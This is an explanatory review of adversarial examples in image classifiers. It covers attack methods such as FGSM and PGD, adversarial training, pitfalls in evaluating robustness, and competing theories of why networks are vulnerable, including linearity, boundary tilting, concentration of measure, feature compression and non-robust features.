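# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether the causes are being addressed

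## What is an adversarial example, and what must an explanation of it account for?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it correctly. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Such a network can correctly label nearly all of a set of new photographs and still mislabel almost every one of them after a change that a person wouldn't notice.

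Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them their name. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly. For each one, they picked a wrong class and used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures printed in the paper as "ostrich". Over 64 such pictures, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. They were puzzled that a network could do well on photographs from outside its training set and still misclassify near-copies of them.

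The best-known picture in the field comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They moved every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture, reports that the network classified the photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

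A classifier g turns an image x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, into K scores, one per class. Let c be the correct class. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of d numbers, and succeeds if the highest score in g(x + δ) belongs to a class other than c, x + δ is still a valid image, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number that measures the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ.

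The choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in L∞, which lets every value change by up to about 3% of its range. Changing every value by the full amount gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could instead switch three of the 3,072 values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest unchanged.

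Both norms are stand-ins for how different two images look to a person, and they work only while ε is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It can be zero even when ordinary accuracy is high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a WideResNet, a common type of image network, with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

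### How an attack works, and why it only gives an upper bound

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are for a labelled image. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and use the same calculus to change the pixels so that the loss rises, which is called a white-box attack. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda image in one step, using what they called the fast gradient sign method. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, kept only its sign, and moved the value by ε in that direction.

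A gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the attacker computed it, so many small steps usually do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the small steps. Its update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, c)) )

The search starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step the attacker computes ∇ₓL, which tells for every pixel value whether raising it would raise the loss, and moves all the values by a small amount α in the harmful direction. Then comes Π, the projection: any value that has drifted further than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the valid range goes back inside it. The attacker repeats this a fixed number of times and checks whether the answer has changed. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, all on the 0–255 scale. (The name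 says "descent" because the method descends the negative of the loss.)

The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same search. It perturbs the training images to maximise the current network's loss, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. In symbols, the goal is to find weights θ that minimise the average over the data of max L(θ, x + δ, c), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

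PGD searches for the most damaging point within the budget but may not find it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy fell because the search improved, not because the network changed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and measuring the true value would require searching every point within the budget.

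The bound can be very loose. In early tests, a defence called defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one way this happens. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but on one published CIFAR-10 model it restored the gradient and let PGD work. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published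 models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and lower by more than 10% for 13 of them.

AutoAttack became the scoring method of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automatically built stronger combinations of attacks and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 top defences on the leaderboard. A fixed test can also miss a weakness peculiar to one defence, so careful evaluators add an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the output, instead gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on data such as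 CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

A perturbation made for one network can also fool another. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker target a network without having its weights, and it turned out to be one of the most informative things about adversarial examples.

### The facts

Many proposed explanations account comfortably for one or two observations. A good one has to cover all of these.

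1. The perturbations are tiny. By a calculation of Salvatore and colleagues, two random points in the space of CIFAR-10 images lie about 22.6 apart in L2 distance. The usual budget allows a move of at most 1.74.

2. They exist for almost every input and almost every architecture. Szegedy and colleagues found them for every sample on every network they studied, including plain linear classifiers with no hidden layers. Averaging over several networks does not remove them either: an ensemble of twelve that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten digits got 91.1% of adversarial examples wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) takes up this generality as a question of theory, with its answer in the title.

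3. They look like noise, but random noise of the same size rarely works. On handwritten digits, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel took one of Szegedy and colleagues' networks to 0% accuracy, while random noise of 0.1 caused it no errors at all. Even noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable left about half of the answers correct. Random changes push a score up at some pixels and down at others, and on average they cancel. Training on random noise is correspondingly useless as a defence: Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 86.2% under the one-step attack after such training, against 89.4% without it.

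4. They transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations just large enough to defeat one network raised the error of a network trained on the other half to only 5.9%, but the same perturbations scaled up to 0.1 raised it to 43%, while random noise of that size left it below 3%. The errors also tend to agree. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both failed on the same adversarial example, Goodfellow and colleagues found that they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Accidents of a single training run would not behave like this, which counts heavily against explaining the whole phenomenon by overfitting.

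5. Networks trained on them with "wrong" labels still learn something true. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained on images whose labels matched only the adversarial perturbation, and the resulting networks did well on ordinary test images.

6. Robustness is costly to obtain. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, and their adversarially trained one reached 87.3%. Robustness also took much larger networks. Small ones trained against PGD sometimes collapsed and gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the ordinary task. And seven steps of PGD mean seven extra gradient computations for every update of the weights.

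Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that adversarial training makes a network's inner workings much easier for people to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed something similar in 2014, when the weights of their adversarially trained network became more localised.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function from the input to a number, which measures a pattern such as how furry the object in a picture is. A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small perturbation to the input can reverse the link between them.

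Gorton and Lewis take the word "feature" from interpretability research, where it means a direction in a network's activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute. In this picture, a layer's activations are a sum of such directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. "Feature direction" is the safer term. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. This causes interference, where the readout of one feature responds when it shouldn't because another, overlapping feature is active.

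"Feature" can mean a pattern in the images, which exists whether or not any network uses it. It can also mean a direction in a trained network, which interference can activate even when the image doesn't contain the corresponding pattern. The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper plays on that of Ilyas and colleagues, and readers who assume "feature" means the same thing in both will see a sharper contradiction between the papers than there is.

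### What would establish a cause

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Sufficiency is the easiest claim to prove, often in a model simple enough to solve on paper, but proving it does not show that real networks fail for that reason. A cause is necessary if vulnerability disappears without it, and dominant if it accounts for most of the failures of real networks. Someone trying to fix the problem mostly wants to know which cause is dominant.

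Non-robust features are sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they are not necessary. Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings do not exclude other causes, and they cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that exploit no non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind. Experiments are needed to determine how many failures non-robust features explain.

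A successful attack does not settle the matter. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method from their linear explanation and took its success as evidence for the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption underneath, that a network acts as a linear function in the region around an input. Images and their adversarial counterparts turned out to lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack works anyway. (Many slight bends can still add up to a nearly straight line, so the result tells against the assumption as stated more than against every version of the linear account.)

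Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found higher robust accuracy where the perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, had fewer dimensions. This correlation is consistent with their claim that networks cannot become robust until that dimension falls. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also appear if adversarial training lowered the dimension as a by-product while something else made the networks robust. Distinguishing these explanations would require lowering the dimension by other means, keeping the rest of the network the same, and checking whether robustness followed.

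Gorton and Lewis partly carried out such a test for superposition. In toy networks, they could raise or lower the amount of superposition by changing the data, and vulnerability mostly rose and fell with it. They could not do this in ResNet18, a real image network, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training and found less superposition, by an indirect measure, in the more robust ones. Because this experiment intervened on robustness rather than superposition, it cannot show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust. They claim only that superposition is "at least one causal factor".

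Testing a suspected cause by intervening on it can mislead, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A change that merely flattens a network's gradients will raise its measured robust accuracy under PGD, just as removing a cause would. The gain means little until it holds up under AutoAttack and an adaptive attack.

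## Do high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable?

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A photograph from ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, has 150,528 at the size most networks take. Several explanations of adversarial examples are based on this large number of values. The most sweeping are theorems about every possible classifier, and if photographs met their assumptions, better training would not help.

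### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each value of an input image x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this raises the score by εmn, so for fixed ε and m the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

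Suppose all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size m, and ε = 8/255. Changing each input value by ε then contributes about 0.031m, and 3,072 contributions with the same sign add up to about 96m. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.031m × √3072, or 1.7m. The attacker's perturbation therefore has about √3072 ≈ 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size. This accounts for the weakness of random noise and suggests how changes too small to see could add up to a large one.

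Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten digit progressively further along the attack direction, the network's scores changed along a few straight segments, and its answer stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. Near-linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a perturbation's effect depends mainly on its direction, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a direction that fools one network should fool the others.

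"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a less linear model, an RBF network, which gives a class a high score only near a stored pattern. Under the one-step attack with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network got 55.4% of the digits wrong, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network built from linear pieces. This supports the linear account, though the shallow RBF network was a poor classifier to begin with, and the deeper versions that resisted attack couldn't fit their training data.

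### Why dimension alone is not enough

The calculation leaves out that the score w·x is also a sum over n inputs, so it grows with n too. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and tested it by classifying handwritten 3s and 7s. They trained one linear classifier on the usual 28 × 28 pixel images and another on copies enlarged to 200 × 200, which have more than 50 times as many inputs. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making a classifier misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

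Whether the linear explanation still holds despite this depends on how closely an image's own values line up with the weights. In the CIFAR-10 example, with a typical pixel value of 0.5, the score would be about 1,536m if every pixel pushed it in the same direction, and the attacker's 96m would hardly matter. If the pixels' contributions had random signs, most of them would cancel, leaving a score of about 28m, much smaller than the attacker's change. The linear explanation requires something close to the second case, and the number of inputs alone isn't enough to determine which case applies.

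Tanay and Griffin built an example of the first case. Their images were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier separated the two classes perfectly, giving almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the point where the classifier's answer changes, and a person couldn't name the class of that image either. So a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs need not have adversarial examples.

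High dimension isn't necessary either. Suppose two classes in a plane are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their points vary by only about 0.001 in the second coordinate. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has its boundary at distance 1 from each centre. If the second coordinate is then given ten times the weight of the first, the boundary tilts until it runs almost along the line on which the data lie. The classifier still gets practically every point right, because the second coordinate is always close to zero, but changing that coordinate by 0.1 is now enough to move a point across the boundary. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers. By the same geometry, the distance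 from a typical point to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

High dimension does make tilting easier. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary very little along thousands of fine-grained patterns, and a network can tilt along any of them without losing accuracy. It is less clear why it would. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, strong tilting appeared when they weakened regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights, and they concluded that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting. This explanation fits deep networks badly, because overfitting can't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Adversarial examples caused by tilting would transfer if the low-variance directions carried some real information about the label. Tanay and Griffin allow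 for this, since on some tasks the most accurate linear classifier is itself tilted.

### Why random noise fails to reveal the weakness

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. A perturbation crosses it only if its component perpendicular to the boundary is at least r. A random perturbation of length L in d dimensions is spread over all of them, so its component in any one direction is typically about L/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, random noise ten times as long as the smallest successful attack typically covers less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary, and the chance that it crosses is about one in 70 million. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that this chance shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

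They also split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, trained a network on each pair, and found a successful attack for about 90% of the test images. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. With noise up to five times as long as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 perturbations succeeded on 2.6% of the images. At ten times the length, this rose to 41%. On ImageNet, where each image has 49 times as many input values, noise ten times as long as the attack succeeded on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for a standard network. A developer who tests a network with random noise could easily conclude wrongly that it is stable.

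A safety margin between the data and the decision boundary makes a classifier's weakness harder to detect with random noise. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical images lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise does reveal the weakness in that case. But a classifier that keeps even a small distance from its data will pass the noise test and can still fail under attack.

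The 41% is far higher than a flat boundary would allow. At one in 70 million per attempt, 2,000 attempts should succeed on about one image in 35,000. The attack in the experiment may not have found the shortest route to the boundary, in which case the noise was more than ten times as long as the true minimum. Alternatively, the boundary may curve around the image and come close in many directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the curved boundary in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. In an ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. A strictly linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, because its answer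 depends only on the differences between ten lists of weights.

That counts against strict linearity, and another of their measurements fits poorly with the claim that networks are too linear. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and also made it flatter. If too much linearity were the whole problem, one might expect the robust network's boundary to be more curved. The measurement and the claim can both be right, since Goodfellow and colleagues were concerned with how fast the scores change, and a flat boundary can still lie far from the images. But in that case, describing vulnerable networks as "too linear" is a poor guide to what a robust network should look like.

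### Theorems that apply to every classifier

The arguments so far concern particular kinds of classifier. In 2018 three groups tried to prove a more general result, using a property of high-dimensional space called concentration of measure. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever you draw it. More generally, if a region covers half of the sphere, almost every point outside the region is close to it. A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, so almost every input should be close to a region with a different label.

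Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied an artificial task in which the two classes are points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They proved that if a classifier gets any fraction of the inner sphere wrong, most points on that sphere must be close to an error. For a given error rate, this distance shrinks like 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. If 1% of the inner sphere is misclassified, a typical point is at most about 0.10 from an error, and if one in a million points is misclassified, at most about 0.21. For comparison, two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart.

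The theorem links ordinary errors to adversarial ones, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that has neither. A classifier that computes a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors, and an attacker has to move a point by 0.15 to fool it. The theorem also assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the even coverage. They let each class have any distribution on a sphere (or in a cube, like the space of pixel values) as long as its density is bounded. Let V be the density of a class at its densest point, relative to an even spread. For any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of a sphere of radius 1, the share of its images that are both correctly classified and free of adversarial examples within ε is at most

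V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, everything after V in the bound comes to about one in 7.4 million. If the class were spread evenly (V = 1), practically every image would be vulnerable. But once V exceeds 7.4 million, the bound is larger than 1 and the theorem no longer rules anything out. In so many dimensions, a slight concentration is enough to do this. A class that is spread evenly except that 23 of its 3,072 coordinates each have a fixed sign has V = 2²³, about 8.4 million. Photographs are far more concentrated than this, because almost every pixel resembles its neighbours.

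*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids the assumption about density. It assumes that images come from a smooth function, the generator, whose input z is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. If a classifier divides the space of z into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of the points lie within 2 of the border between them, whatever the border's shape. With 100 random numbers, a typical z has length 10, so 2 is a modest step. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, then at least 95% of images can be given a different label by a change of at most 2L. The generator can also produce the changed image, so it looks no less natural than the original.

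This theorem is uninformative when L is large. Pictures of cats may not change gradually into pictures of trucks. If they don't, a generator that makes realistic images of both has to change its output very sharply somewhere between them, which makes L large.

A more general reason to doubt that either of the last two theorems explains the failures of image networks is that both hold for every way of labelling images, including the correct one. If photographs satisfied the assumptions with constants small enough to matter at ε = 8/255, almost every photograph would have a neighbour within that budget that really belonged to another class, and people would see a different object in it. But people still see the original object, which is why these inputs count as adversarial examples. So the theorems must not apply to natural images at the budgets researchers use, either because the images are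 too concentrated or because there are sharp gaps between classes. The debate about machine and human perception covers how concentrated the images are and how much larger a network's own version of each class is.

### The feature compression theorem

More recently, some researchers have assumed that a robust classifier exists and tried to explain why networks are less robust. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) proposed that compression causes the fragility. A classifier has to discard most of what is in an image, such as lighting and background, and bases its answer on a much shorter list of numbers. They proved that if a random linear map turns N inputs into M numbers, an attacker needs to change the input by only about √(M/N) of the distance to the other class. For 784 pixels mapped to ten numbers, that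 is about 11% of the distance. Random noise has to be far larger to do the same harm, because most of it falls in directions that the map discards.

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) turned this idea into a sharper theorem. The theorem compares a network with an optimal classifier, which gives an input the label of the nearest genuine data point. It shows that the network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the optimal classifier's.

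The set-up is artificial. It starts with a d-by-d matrix A of random numbers from a normal distribution. Each list z of d plus and minus ones gives an "image" x = Az, which is the sum of A's columns with the signs in z. The image's label is the last sign in z. This gives 2ᵈ images, half of them in each class. Each column has a length of about √d, and with high probability every image is at least a constant times √d away from every image in the other class. The optimal classifier therefore withstands perturbations whose size grows like √d.

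If a linear network outputs exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, its output can't depend on the first d − 1 signs, so its weights must be perpendicular to the first d − 1 columns of A. That leaves only one direction in d dimensions. The last column, which carries the label, has length about √d, but its component along that direction is only about 1, however large d is. The network's output depends only on this component, so an attacker can flip the output with a perturbation of constant size.

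A simpler example, not taken from Gao and colleagues, gives the same ratio. Two classes have their centres at (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1). A classifier that adds up all d coordinates has its boundary at a distance of √d from each centre. One that uses only the first coordinate also classifies both centres correctly, but its boundary is at distance 1. With 3,072 coordinates, the margins are 55 and 1. A robust linear classifier exists in this example, so a network would be vulnerable only if it learned a different one. In Gao and colleagues' theorem, only one set of weights meets the conditions for the linear network. The optimal classifier does better because it isn't linear.

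The theorem therefore covers linear networks of any depth, but these can compute only linear functions. For non-linear networks, the result holds only in a small region around an input, where the network is close to linear. Even there, the 1/√d ratio follows only if the gradients of the two class scores and the difference between the two classes all point in independent random directions. This is a strong assumption for a trained network, whose gradients ought to point at least partly towards the other class.

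The experiments are small. With d = 12, Gao and colleagues trained 50 linear networks, of which 20 fitted the data perfectly. In 18 of those 20, the weights pointed nearly in the direction the theory predicted. For those 18, the perturbation needed to fool the network averaged 36% of that needed to fool the optimal classifier, and the theory predicted 33%. On handwritten digits, they took five 7s and erased part of each until the network classified it as a 1. They used half the distance between the original and the altered image as an estimate of the perturbation needed to fool an optimal classifier. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that distance, so at the top of the range the network was nearly as robust as the optimal classifier by this estimate.

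On ImageNet, they used four photographs of springer spaniels and took half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound as the optimal figure. The attacks needed perturbations only 6% to 8% as large. That is a real gap, but 1/√d would be much smaller, about 0.2% at that network's standard input size. The true percentage could be lower, because the attack may not have found the smallest perturbation, or higher, because the nearest hound in a collection of photographs is surely further away than the nearest possible picture of a hound.

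### Is it the root cause?

Lu argued in a University of Iowa press release (2026) that fragility is a mathematical consequence of feature compression, and not just a matter of non-robust features in the training data. The same group's two-page summary has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), which fits the results better. The theorem shows that compression is sufficient for fragility in linear networks on a particular kind of random data. Gao and colleagues argue that compression is also necessary for fragility, provided the size of the network's gradient doesn't change dramatically in the region of interest. They leave more general data, architectures and training methods to future work.

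Another problem is how Gao and colleagues measure compression. They use the angle θ between the direction that changes the network's scores fastest and the direction of the nearest point in the other class. If the gradient has about the same size everywhere, an attacker needs roughly |cos θ| times the distance required when moving straight towards that point, so a small cosine and a short attack are nearly the same fact. Tanay and Griffin had already used a similar angle in 2016, measured from the line between the class averages, to quantify the strength of adversarial examples in linear classifiers. The angle describes what goes wrong well, but a root cause would also explain why training leaves the gradient pointing the wrong way, which the theorem assumes for non-linear networks.

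Nobody has yet made a realistic network compress less, kept everything else the same, and checked whether it became more robust. There are also other proposals for what the compression consists of. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, 2025) traces vulnerability to packing many features into few dimensions, and presents this as a complement to explanations based on data or architecture.

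### Whether a robust classifier can exist

Reducing many numbers to a few does not make a classifier fragile. A classifier could compute the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and pick the class with the smallest distance. This would reduce 3,072 numbers to ten. A perturbation of length r can change each distance by at most r, so the answer for a genuine image stays correct until r reaches half the gap between classes. High dimension therefore doesn't prevent robustness as long as there is a gap.

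Goodfellow and colleagues made a related point in 2014. A network with at least one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including functions that stay constant around each training image. But ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

So the literature on dimension gives no good reason to think that adversarial examples are unavoidable for photographs at the perturbation sizes usually studied. But they may still be hard to avoid. The nearest-member classifier needs a complete list of what every class can look like, which is available in Gao and colleagues' artificial problem but not for real categories such as cats. A network trained on only some thousands of examples per class has to infer which differences between images matter, and it can be wrong in thousands of directions without losing any accuracy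 on its test set.

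## Do networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of the fine-grained patterns to which networks become sensitive carry real information about the label. If the patterns were meaningless, the sensitivity would be a mistake that better training might remove. But ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that an attacker can reverse them with an equally faint perturbation. The network then misclassifies the image because it relies on a pattern that was predictive before the attacker changed it.

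### Useful and robust features

The formal definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

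E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

so that f still points to the right class on average after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Since ε is part of the definition, a feature can be robust at one budget and non-robust at a larger one.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first number alone identifies the class correctly 84% of the time. The second is almost never wrong, because each class average lies five standard deviations from the midpoint. After scaling, E[y · f], the average product of the class label and the number, is 0.71 for the first number and 0.98 for the second. If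 an attacker can move each number by up to 0.2, these values can fall to 0.57 and −0.98, so the second number now indicates the wrong class almost every time.

The most accurate linear classifier for this example gives the second number 250 times the weight of the first. Its boundary is tilted in Tanay and Griffin's sense, but the tilt improves accuracy because the direction in which the data vary least is also the most informative. Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind, with two bell-shaped classes. They proved that, for a given total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. In their model, adversarial training learns the correct class averages but overestimates how much the data vary in the narrow directions. This shifts weight away from fragile features and somewhat reduces accuracy.

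### Training on images that keep only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to filter out fragile features, because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones by hand. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to minimise the L2 distance between the two images' activations in the network's second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the class scores. They gave the adjusted image the label of the original training image it was made to match.

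Whatever the robust network ignores stays in x′ as it was in the randomly chosen starting image. It therefore has no systematic connection with the label, so learning it would not help a network trained on the new images predict labels. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
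|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images made with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third row is a control that uses the same procedure, except that g comes from an ordinarily trained network. The resulting images mostly look like their random starting images, so they seem mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on them still classified clean images well. That network had no robustness, so the robustness in the second row must come from the choice of network used as the filter.

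Two more checks support that result. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they changed the second network's architecture, so the images are not just a coded copy of the first network's weights. Robust accuracy at 0.25 fell by no more than 2% when they ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps or switched to Carlini and Wagner's loss.

The second row is still far below the fourth. Part of the gap at 0.25 comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images, since the network's robust accuracy was 62.5% on new robustified images and 48.3% on ordinary ones. But even its accuracy on robustified images was well below that of the adversarially trained network.

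### Training on the attacker's labels

In the second experiment, only the perturbation connected each training image with its label. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each image and ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network classify the image as that target. They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, so the image looked unchanged. They then relabelled each image with its target class, trained a new network on the relabelled images, and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

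With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes.

Even with random target labels, a network could still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Before the attack, the feature is uncorrelated with the random labels, but each attack shifts it towards the assigned class, and a network could learn from the slight correlation this creates. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces of robust features could explain an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of a total of 88%.

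Ilyas and colleagues had closed the loophole with a second version, in which the target was always the next class on the list. Every picture labelled "deer" then shows a cat, and a shift of 0.1 is too small to reverse the cat feature. A network that learned from the visible content would call clean cats deer. The network trained on this set classified 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class. When they built the set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, a network trained on it classified 5.8% correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. Evidently, perturbations with the same size limit added few fragile features to the images when the attacked network didn't rely on them.

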